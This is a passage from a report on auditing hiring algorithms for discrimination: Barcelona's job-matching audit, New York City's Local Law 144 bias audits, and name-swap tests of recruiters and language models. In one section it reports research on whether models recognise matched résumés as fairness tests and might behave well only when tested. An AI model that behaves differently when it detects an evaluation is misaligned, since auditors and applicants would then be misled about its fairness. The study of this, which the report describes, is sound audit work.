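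The z-test would still detect this gap, with a z of about 3.6. If the mistakes are related to who passes, for example if the software mainly mislabels members of group B who live in richer areas, the measured gap could be too large or too small. An employer that infers group membership should therefore check its guesses against a sample of people who have stated their group, and publish the error rate with the ratio.

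Asking applicants directly is better, provided that answering is voluntary and the answers stay separate from the application. Under the guidelines, if an employer keeps no data and a group is underrepresented in its workforce, the agencies may infer adverse impact. Employers will have less reason to keep data if the EEOC drops the record-keeping duty. Olson and Savage (2026) reported in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* that the agency also voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending the yearly workforce demographic reports it has collected since 1966. Those reports cover employees, not applicants, so they do not show selection rates, but the EEOC has used them to decide where to look for discrimination.

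### The Barcelona Activa audit

An audit of Barcelona's public employment service shows how much these choices matter. Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, matches registered job seekers to vacancies using a search platform from the vendor TalentClue. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

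The process has seven stages:

1. An employer sends in a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst searches the platform.
5. The platform returns matching profiles.
6. The analyst picks a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides.

The platform lets analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody records which filters or keywords they use, or who was left out of the search results. The vendor didn't tell the agency or the auditor how its matching works.

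Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. At the shortlisting stage, the picture was different:

| Comparison | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs paying €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Jobs paying over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
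| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

There was no significant gap in jobs paying less than €15,000. The agency also matched women to vacancies with minimum salaries that were on average €1,147 lower than those for men, and women's were lower in 15 of 20 sectors.

The audit presents this as overall parity hiding unequal treatment. That is true, but part of the contrast comes from comparing parity in who was hired with disparities in who was shortlisted. Women's shortlisting rate was below men's in every age group, so the shortlisting rates for all ages combined would probably also have shown some gap. The hiring figures are also less reliable than the shortlisting figures, because the agency doesn't systematically collect data on what happens after it sends out a shortlist.

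The data included no candidates over 55, although they make up 15.6% of the city's active labour force. The audit lists three possible explanations: they never registered, searches excluded them, or somebody removed them from the dataset. A complete absence looks more like a data problem, but nobody could check, which is itself a failure of record-keeping.

The results for smaller groups are less certain. Analysts shortlisted non-binary candidates 3.5% of the time, against 11.9% for men, but only 285 entries were for non-binary candidates. One person can appear in many entries, so these may represent far fewer than 285 people. Candidates from other EU countries had a selection-rate ratio of 0.565 compared with Spanish candidates. Language skills might explain some of that gap, but the audit had no data on them.

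The most serious limitation is that the data contain nothing on qualifications, skills or experience, so the audit can't show whether women and men with similar records had different chances, or separate the platform's effect from the analysts' choices. The audit also reports that 24% of records have no gender listed. That figure may not refer to entries, since the audit includes more than 240,000 entries each for men and for women.

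The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Halving both groups' rates would by itself have cut the gap to a little over 3 points, so women's relative position seems to have improved, although the reason is unknown.

Galdón-Clavell founded Eticas, which sells bias audits and auditing software, and the audit recommends continuous monitoring that firms like Eticas could provide. EU research money funded the work. The commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about the recommendation, but the disparities don't depend on it. An outside auditor brought them to light only in 2026, though the system was in use by September 2017.

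### From a disparity to a criterion

The invented employer's ratio of 0.67 could also result from a degree requirement, or from a recruiting drive that brought in many beginners from group B. Finding the deduction for career gaps requires comparing applicants by their features as well as their group. Only 1% of applicants with long career gaps advance, compared with 11.5% of everyone else. Among applicants without long gaps, group B's selection rate is at least 91% of group A's. Together these figures are strong evidence that career gaps are the cause, but the employer can calculate them only if it kept its logs.

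Even then, the employer hasn't learned whether the deduction is harmful, which depends on how well people with long gaps do the job.

An acceptable ratio doesn't rule out a problem either. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino note that equal selection rates don't show that a model judges individuals accurately, and they recommend changing applicants' features to see how the model responds. Suppose the employer keeps the gap deduction but adds points for a second language, which is more common in group B, until the system advances 620 people from A and 380 from B. The ratio is now 0.92 and z is 1.4, the same as if the employer had removed the deduction. But people with long gaps still hardly ever pass, and places that might have gone to them have gone to other members of group B.

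## What New York City's compulsory bias audits have caught

New York City's Local Law 144 requires some employers to have an outsider compare selection rates every year, and to publish the results. It was the first law to require such audits of commercial hiring software, so it is the best test so far of whether compulsory publication catches harmful criteria. The city passed it in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

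### What the law requires, and who decides whether it applies

An employer that uses a covered tool must get an independent audit each year, post a summary on its website, and tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool and what the tool assesses. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1,500 per violation per day. The audit reports impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but leaves out age and disability. Candidates can ask for an alternative process, but the employer has to offer one only if another law requires it.

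The law sets no limit on the disparity, so the hypothetical employer could publish its ratio of 0.67, keep using the tool and still comply fully.

The law defines a covered tool narrowly. The tool must use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and it must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets the second condition if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

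For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts and analysed the public comments on the city's rules. Civil society groups had asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to exempt themselves, but industry asked to keep it, and the city did. The researchers also read the definition as excluding tools whose weights people set by hand, even if those weights are deliberately discriminatory. The invented employer's tool would probably be exempt if somebody had typed in all its weights, including the gap deduction.

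Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge the decision.

### How many employers have published an audit

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for bias audits in autumn 2023. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers then checked the students' findings, emailed the employers, and counted 18 employers with audit reports (5%) and 13 with notices to candidates (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

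The 95% of employers may not all have broken the law, because some may not use such tools and others may have decided that theirs are exempt. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether there should have been one. The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sends only to applicants.

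A longer search found more audits, but still few. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that hundreds of hours of searching had turned up 116 audits from 31 organisations by November 2024. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. The law requires a new audit every year, but the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

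### What the published audits show

Of those 116 audits, 53% include at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios among 386. The two results are closer than they look, because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to be included in the 53%. Some of the low ratios will be due to chance in small groups. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone.

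The audits catch disparities, but they don't identify the criterion responsible, and the law doesn't require employers to look for it. They also seldom show how long a disparity has lasted. Employers are supposed to state when they first used the tool, but Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find that date in 86% of the audits.

Some of the numbers are hard to trust. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 under the law's definition, but 54% of the audits contained one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which group to use for comparison. The law also lets auditors use test data when there isn't enough real data. One audit used scores from a random number generator, and another used test data in which every group passed at the same rate.

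### The median and the real cutoff

If a tool gives each candidate a score, the law's metric is the share of each group that scores above the median. Few employers advance half their applicants, so the metric can miss a disparity at an employer's actual cutoff.

Suppose half of the invented employer's applicants meet the basic requirements and score between 60 and 100, while the rest score below 40. The tool deducts 15 points for a long career gap, and the cutoff for the top 1,000 is about 80. A qualified applicant with such a gap scores 70 instead of 85 and is rejected. But 70 is still well above the median, so the audit counts this person as a success.

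| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 6,000 | 4,000 | |
| Above the median | 3,050 (50.8%) | 1,950 (48.8%) | 0.96 |
| Above the real cutoff | 690 (11.5%) | 310 (7.75%) | 0.67 |

With these scores, the audit would report 0.96 whether or not the employer used the deduction. The result depends on how the scores are spread. If each group's scores followed a bell curve of the same width, the ratio at the median would be slightly above 0.8, so the audit would show a much milder disparity that passes the four-fifths rule.

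This also happens with real scores. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) examined ten models that a recruitment company used to score 77,460 candidates from 0 to 100, with a pass mark of 50. They checked each model by sex and by ethnicity, which made 20 comparisons. In three of them, a group had a ratio above 0.8 at the median but below 0.8 at the pass mark. One model gave candidates of two or more races a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the pass mark. In a fourth comparison, a group's ratio was below 0.8 at the median but not at the pass mark. The researchers work for Holistic AI, which sells these audits, but they were criticising the metric that their firm has to use.

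Their proposed alternatives measure the ratio across all possible cutoffs, which is sensible when nobody knows the cutoff in advance. They agree that measuring at the actual cutoff is better when the employer has already chosen one, as this company had.

### Pooled data and missing data

The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose the invented employer's vendor has four other clients of the same size that don't deduct points for gaps, and each advances 620 people from group A and 380 from group B. The pooled selection rates are 10.6% and 9.15%, a ratio of 0.87. All five employers can post that figure, including the one whose own ratio is 0.67.

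Readers of an audit often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted it. Gerchick and colleagues found that different companies had posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue with identical results, and thought it likely that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had published figures from the same underlying analyses. Pooling data across employers may explain this, and the law permits it, but a JetBlue applicant still can't learn how the tool treats people who apply to JetBlue.

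Missing data is probably the bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several audits they far outnumbered the applicants whose group was known. To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the range of possible selection rates for each group:

passed / (applied + missing) ≤ selection rate ≤ (passed + missing) / (applied + missing)

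The lower bound counts every person with missing data as a member of the group who was rejected, and the upper bound counts them all as members who passed. If 40 of a group's 400 known applicants pass and data is missing for another 100 people, the group's true rate could be anywhere from 8% to 28%. If the top group's rate is 11%, the true ratio could be as low as 0.73, compared with the reported 0.91.

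On this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. If the missing people belong to each group in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure falls to 28%. That is more realistic, but still high for audits that some vendors and auditors present as proof that a tool is unbiased.

The rules forbid auditors to guess people's race or sex, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that it still happens. One client had no data on sex and assumed a 50/50 split. Auditors also struggled to get data from vendors, who cited trade secrets and non-disclosure agreements. One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Cen and Alur point out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool and what evidence to collect.

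### Why an employer might keep a bad result private

An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67 gives rejected applicants and federal regulators the first piece of evidence for a discrimination case. If it publishes nothing, it risks city fines, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day. They note that a lawsuit can cost much more. The chance of being fined has also been small, so a lawyer could reasonably advise the employer not to publish.

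Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. In the auditors' experience, many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) counted 25 companies that had posted reports, two of which later removed them.

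Concealment can't fully explain the missing audits, since so many of the published ones contain a low ratio. But the published audits probably show better results than the full set would, and nobody knows how much better.

### What the Comptroller found

The state comptroller's office audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. The city had relied mainly on complaints, and DCWP said it had received none as of September 2024. Misrouted calls may be one reason, since 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, another firm that sells these audits.

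Most rejected applicants wouldn't have known to call anyway, because they had no way of telling whether a covered tool had scored them.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as data, methods and the auditor's independence. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Its review also could not have covered employers that published nothing, because the 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled.

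Wright and colleagues read the law as giving the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The comptroller's auditors concluded that it could investigate without one but rarely did.

DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, monitor the yearly deadline and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it cited limited resources, said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and declined to search for violators proactively or to study why so few people complain. Without such a search, it has little basis for judging how widespread non-compliance is. It also wouldn't commit to investigating all the potential violations the auditors had found.

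The department has become more aggressive in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research division. Much of the new activity concerns pricing and subscriptions, but WilmerHale also advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The city council has ordered a study of how these tools affect employees, in City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026).

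### The case for the law

One auditor called Local Law 144 "the first pancake", meaning a first attempt that usually turns out badly but improves later ones. Before 2023, there was almost no market for auditing hiring software. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 audit firms, and some auditors now do more than the law requires. For example, *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds checks of governance and risk to the required ratios.

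Audits can also change what happens inside a company. Auditors described clients who at first insisted the data must be wrong but eventually accepted the results. One said the audit left a client with a single document describing its AI system, which staff could then discuss. Wright and colleagues, who otherwise criticize the law, think it is most likely to work by making employers measure their tools and ask whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Whether its applicants are better off depends on how fair its recruiters are, which the law doesn't require anyone to measure.

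The law requires auditors in this new market to have no financial stake in the outcome, but they need no licence, and some also sell their clients advice on fixing the problems they find. Groves and colleagues heard that employers had some early audits done in-house, reasoning that another department counted as independent.

Many of the law's faults have fairly simple remedies that need no new science. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file audits in a public register before using a tool, keep old audits online, and report results that reflect their actual cutoffs. They also want employers to report selection rates for applicants whose group is unknown. The register would have saved the researchers most of the hundreds of hours they spent on their study.

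The incentive to hide a bad result is harder to remove. The city could protect employers that publish from some lawsuits, but only the state and federal governments could block claims under their own laws, and such protection would weaken the position of the applicants the audits are meant to help. Compulsory filing avoids that problem, but an employer can escape it by declaring its tool exempt, so the definition of a covered tool is the most important thing to fix. Wright and colleagues would cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result.

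## Sending matched applications through the system

In a matched-application test, also called a correspondence audit, a tester sends an employer many pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. One name is common in group A and the other in group B. If the employer keeps inviting the first applicant and not the second, the names must be the reason. This test avoids two problems with comparing selection rates. Missing data on race or sex doesn't matter, because the tester chooses which group each applicant appears to belong to. The employer also can't attribute the difference to qualifications, because both applicants have the same ones.

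### What the tests found in human recruiters

*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces the method to US civic groups that worked with researchers in the 1940s and 1950s to document racial discrimination before it was illegal. In the 1970s the federal housing department funded large studies in which testers looked for homes in person. Written applications later became the usual method, partly because two testers are never quite alike and both know what the study is about.

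For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 made-up résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. Résumés with white-sounding names got a callback 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience. Stronger résumés got 27% more callbacks than weaker ones when the name sounded white, but only 8% more when it sounded Black, a difference that could be due to chance.

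*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reported a much bigger test, with 83,643 applications to 108 large companies. About 24% of applicants heard back, and having a Black-sounding name lowered the chance by 2.1 percentage points. A test that sends each employer only a few applications can detect discrimination in a labour market, but it can't show which employers are responsible. The researchers tried to apply for 125 jobs at each company, so they could identify 23 companies that very probably discriminated against Black applicants. Those 23 accounted for nearly 40% of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

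### Designing a test for software

Software is easier to test than people because it responds immediately, and a tester with access to it can submit thousands of applications in a day.

The tester first has to choose a signal of race or gender, such as a name, and check that the model infers the intended group from it. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, changed the names and pronouns in real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. They then asked the models to state each altered applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

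Everything else must be balanced between the groups, which is easy to get wrong. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) reworded one of their prompts and found what looked like a penalty of about 0.4 points, on a scale of 1 to 5, for Black-sounding names. It appeared because their schedule had assigned those names to weaker applications. When they gave every application the same mix of names, the penalty disappeared.

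The applications should also be near the cutoff. If every made-up applicant is excellent, they will all pass under any name.

Even in a good test, most pairs reveal nothing about bias, because both applicants pass or both fail. The informative pairs are the discordant ones, in which one passes and the other doesn't. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the applicant from A passes, and c the number in which only the applicant from B does. If names make no difference, b and c should be about equal, like heads and tails. McNemar's test measures how far apart they are:

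χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A result above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The gap in pass rates is (b − c) divided by the total number of pairs.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran 24,024 pairs of matched applications through GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023. The model treated both applicants alike in 94% of pairs. It advanced only the applicant with the white-sounding name in 953 pairs, and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points, is far larger than chance would explain (χ² = 509² / 1,396, or about 186).

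Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. A two-proportion z-test, which treats these as 48,048 unrelated applicants, gives a z of about 8, while the equivalent figure from the paired data is 13.6.

A tester needs roughly 7.84 × d / g² pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap, where g is the gap and d is the share of pairs in which the two applications get different outcomes. Detecting the gap for GPT-3.5 takes only about 1,000 pairs. Detecting a gap of 0.4 percentage points, when outcomes differ in 7% of pairs, takes about 34,000. Small studies therefore tend to find either a large bias or none.

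### What tests of language models have found

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on real postings for entry-level jobs at large US companies. Each model saw one application at a time and answered yes or no to a phone interview. These are six of the results:

| Model and release date | Share advanced | Only white-named applicant advanced | Only Black-named applicant advanced | Gap in points (plus favours white names) |
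|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, July 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b, August 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |

The models differed in which group they favoured, but a gap in either direction is disparate treatment. GPT-3.5 was the only model that favoured white-sounding names. Nine of the other 13 significantly favoured Black-sounding names, though two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 other models tested for sex differences favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

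GPT-3.5's gap is almost the same size as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among human recruiters. But GPT-3.5 advanced 91% of applicants, so it screened out few of them. Its impact ratio would be about 0.98, which easily passes the four-fifths rule, even though roughly 10% of Black-named applicants failed compared with 8% of white-named ones. The model came out in May 2023, and many employers had probably switched to a newer one by the time these researchers published in June 2026.

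The researchers suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the bias and then brought models closer to neutral. That may be right, but their evidence from before the overcorrection comes from a single model. GLM-5.1, the newest model they tested, also has the second-largest gap in favour of Black-sounding names. Gaebler and colleagues had also tested GPT-3.5, on the teaching applications, and found that it rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants somewhat higher than white ones. So even for one model, the direction of the bias seems to depend on the version, the task or the prompt.

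The direction of the bias can also depend on what the model is asked. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found that older models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but most of them then recommended paying her less. A tool that both shortlists people and suggests salaries needs a separate test for each task.

Vohra and Ravikiran got a different result three months after Gao and colleagues. They sent five recent models 40,726 requests about job applications, loan applications and emergency medical cases. The models rated applications one at a time, gave yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applicants together. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons by race and sex across these settings and formats, and none showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

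The two studies disagree less than that suggests. When Vohra and Ravikiran's models rated job applications one at a time, they gave Black-sounding names 0.047 points more on the five-point scale. Gao and colleagues found a gap in the same direction in most newer models, but this one was too small to be significant after the correction. Black-sounding names had a similarly small advantage in loan ratings. Both studies tested Qwen3.5-397B. With 24,024 pairs, Gao and colleagues measured a significant gap of 1.04 points in favour of Black-sounding names. Vohra and Ravikiran, using 12 résumés under 40 names each, found a small gap in the same direction that they couldn't distinguish from zero.

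The small number of résumés probably explains part of the difference. A name changes a yes-or-no decision only for a borderline applicant, and 12 résumés can't include many of those, although in theory the yes-or-no test in hiring could detect an average gap of about half a point across the five models. The choice of models matters too. Gao and colleagues' two largest gaps by race came from GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama, neither of which Vohra and Ravikiran tested.

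Recent large models probably have small average biases by name, more often in favour of Black-sounding names than against them. A small bias can still affect many people, since a gap of one percentage point among 100,000 applicants changes about 1,000 decisions.

### The order of the list

In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the applicant listed first gained about 0.11 places. That was nearly twice the largest effect of race or sex, although the estimates are too uncertain to show that position matters more. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found a strong effect in the opposite direction. All four models were more likely to pick the better of two résumés when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first.

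A tester can account for the effect of order by running each comparison in both orders. The problem is harder for an employer whose software lists applicants alphabetically or by time of application before a model compares them in batches, because the order then affects the screening even though nobody chose it as a criterion.

### When a model recognises the test

Models can recognize four identical résumés under four different names as a test of discrimination. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models such sets and asked in a separate session what the request was for. The models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" every time when given a list of answers, and described it as such a test 89% of the time when answering in their own words.

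A model might behave well only when it detects a test. In these sets, the models ranked all four applicants equal every time. But they did the same when the résumés differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and they described those sets as fairness tests just as often. Equal ranks are also the correct answer for identical résumés, so the experiment can't show whether recognising the test changed the models' behaviour.

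Forbidding ties can exaggerate disparities. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) made nine models choose between pairs of résumés and found an apparent selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which would clearly fail the four-fifths rule. The disparity came largely from the models' preference for whichever résumé they saw first and for more complete résumés. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time, and the disparity vanished.

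Two designs avoid most of this problem. Researchers can send each application on its own, as Gao and colleagues did. When the models Vohra and Ravikiran tested saw a single application, they never said, unprompted, that it was a fairness test. Researchers can also hide the comparison among applicants of varying quality, with each name appearing equally often at each quality level and list position. With this design, the models mentioned a fairness test unprompted only 2% of the time.

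A tester should also plant a known bias in the data and check that the analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this and reliably recovered biases of a quarter of a standard deviation or more, but not smaller ones. Without such a check, finding no bias might only mean that the test was too weak to detect it.

### Résumés without names

An employer who deletes names before the software reads the applications may do little to reduce disparities. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns, colleges and other obvious signs of race and gender, but the disparities in the language model's ratings barely changed. A statistical model could still predict applicants' race and gender quite accurately from what remained.

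Earlier research had attributed much of this leakage to the languages that applicants list, which an employer could also delete. Chen and Xiao therefore gave all 620 of their résumés the same language entry and varied only a section on community activities and interests. The models identified the intended background, such as Chinese, Indian or First Nations, 76% of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but with the faintest clues their success rate ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the model.

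This shows only that a model could discriminate on an anonymous résumé. Chen and Xiao found no detectable effect on shortlisting, but most of their models shortlisted everyone, so there was little chance of finding one. When the models instead scored résumés out of 100, any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points.

### Decisions that change without a pattern

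A language model can also influence decisions by writing summaries for recruiters. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of made-up résumés, changing only the name. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth on how well the applicant suited the job. The facts stayed largely the same, but the fourth sentence sometimes changed. For one chief executive job, a model credited an applicant with "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and with "staff management" under a Black man's.

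The researchers then had two of the same models score the applicants, with a pass mark of 6 out of 10. When these models saw only the fourth sentence of the summary, the same applicant got different decisions under different names 9–10% of the time, compared with 3–6% when they saw the résumé itself. With the whole summary, the rate was 4.4%, so the facts in it seem to offset much of the increase. Models did all the scoring, so the study doesn't show how human recruiters would react.

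The fourth sentence didn't consistently disadvantage any group. McNemar's test can't detect this problem because it only checks whether b and c differ. For example, GPT-oss-120b's gap by race in the table above is close to zero, but 2,803 of its pairs were discordant, twice as many as for GPT-3.5. The model advanced few people, and in about three-fifths of the pairs where anyone passed, only one of the two identical applicants did. Some of this may be random variation unrelated to names, but it still matters to the applicant who failed. A tester should therefore report b + c as well as the gap.

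Running each application twice under the same name takes little effort and shows whether the system's output is stable. Nghiem and colleagues found that 72–88% of the cases where a new name sharply changed the fourth sentence were also unstable when the name stayed the same. An employer can send unstable cases to a person for review without knowing any applicant's race or sex.

### Why the career-gap deduction passes

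The invented employer's tool would get a perfect result in a name-swap test, with no discordant pairs, because it doesn't use names. An applicant with a fourteen-month career gap loses the same number of points under either name. Yet the tool advances group B at a much lower rate than group A, largely because of the deduction for career gaps.

The method's central limit is that swapping names holds all other criteria fixed, including any harmful ones. The test is good at detecting disparate treatment, but it can't detect a proxy that stays the same in both applications. Gaebler and colleagues make the same point about software that deletes names before scoring applications. A name-swap test would correctly show that names have no effect, but it would offer little reassurance about the rest of the application.

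The remedy is to keep the name the same and vary the suspected criterion. An auditor with the employer's logs could take the 1,400 applications with long gaps, remove the gaps and rerun the pool of 10,000. About 140 of the 1,400 would then advance, up from 14. This would give about 126 discordant pairs, all favoring the version without the gap, and a χ² of about 124.

Removing a gap is harder than changing a name. If the auditor fills the fourteen months by extending the previous job, the applicant also gains fourteen months of experience, which may raise the score. Shifting the earlier jobs fourteen months later keeps the experience the same, but the career then starts later, so the applicant may look younger. The safest approach is to test both versions and check whether the results agree.

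The auditor can also vary the gap one month at a time, from ten months to fourteen. If the score falls only between twelve and thirteen, somebody probably wrote a rule with a cutoff there. A gradual decline is more likely to come from a trained model.

Roy and colleagues ran this kind of test on qualifications. They wrote a suitable résumé for each of 14 jobs, then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones. For a software engineering job, the average score one model gave fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when they removed three required qualifications, but the model still shortlisted every version. Scores out of 100 generally revealed more than yes-or-no answers. An auditor who sees only which applicants passed may therefore miss a criterion that affects the score.

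Testing a criterion separately also avoids a problem in the older studies. Bertrand and Mullainathan's stronger résumés had fewer employment gaps, but also more experience and more skills. When they tried to separate these features statistically, gaps seemed to go with slightly more callbacks, which they found counterintuitive. They had randomised the names but not the gaps, so this result is weak evidence about what recruiters think of gaps.

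To decide which criterion to vary, an auditor can look at applicants' complaints, selection rates broken down by feature, and the tool's list of inputs. When a language model does the screening, there may be no such list, so the auditor may have to change each part of the résumé in turn.

### Testing real products from outside

All the language-model studies above used the researchers' own prompts. None tested a product that an employer, lender or landlord had bought, and none covered tenant screening. Vohra and Ravikiran caution that their results don't establish whether any deployed system is fair. A finished product adds its own instructions and filters, and each customer chooses settings, so a good result for the underlying model is weak evidence that the product is fair.

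Kline and colleagues came closer, because they sent their applications through companies' live hiring sites. Of the 108 companies, 83 used an outside hiring platform. The racial gap varied less between platforms than between companies, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 1.9 percentage points, so the researchers doubt that the platforms' software explains why some companies discriminate more. But they couldn't see which applications a person had read. Where a company required a personality test, they made sure every applicant passed, so the experiment couldn't have detected an unfair test. The experiment also ended before employers began using language models to screen applicants.

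Vendors can object that an outside tester used the wrong settings. Vecchione and colleagues describe such a dispute over Amazon's face recognition software, which wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress to police mugshots in a test by the American Civil Liberties Union. The testers had used the default confidence threshold of 80%. Amazon replied that they should have used 99%, as it recommended for police work. In hiring, a test that uses the default settings can also miss a problem. If the invented employer, rather than the vendor, turned on the gap deduction, a test of the vendor's standard product would not detect it.

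Companies can also make testing difficult without meaning to. Kline and colleagues had to drop some employers from later rounds because their job sites had added technical barriers. To avoid detection, the researchers waited a day or two between pairs of applications and never used the same name twice at one company. Testers also face legal risk because websites' terms of use often forbid fake accounts.

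Inventing applicants is even harder outside hiring. A lender or landlord usually checks a credit report, and a made-up person doesn't have one. False statements on a loan or visa application can also be a crime. So a tester may need real volunteers, or permission to run test applications.

It is also unclear how testers can use their results in court. Kline and colleagues describe the legal standing of organisations that test US employers as unresolved. They also doubt that test statistics alone would win a disparate treatment case, though the results could help to build one or help a regulator decide whom to investigate. Government bodies are in a stronger position. New York City's Commission on Human Rights has a mandate to test for discrimination in housing and jobs. The EEOC can start some cases without an applicant's complaint, but from 2016 to 2019 it opened an average of only 13 such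 charges and 138 directed investigations a year.

These tests also raise ethical objections, because they rely on deception and use up the time of people who think they are dealing with a real applicant. Reading an extra résumé takes a recruiter little time, but a fake candidate who gets an interview may displace a real one. Researchers therefore usually stop at the callback. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer. The review found substantial further discrimination after the callback.

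Most of these barriers disappear if the employer or vendor runs the test. It can use a copy of the system, so no real applicant loses a place, and it can see scores as well as decisions. It could also run the test before launch, and so before a harmful criterion has rejected anyone. But an employer that finds a problem this way has the same reason to keep quiet as one whose bias audit had unfavorable results.

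## Testing whether the criteria predict, and looking for less harmful ones

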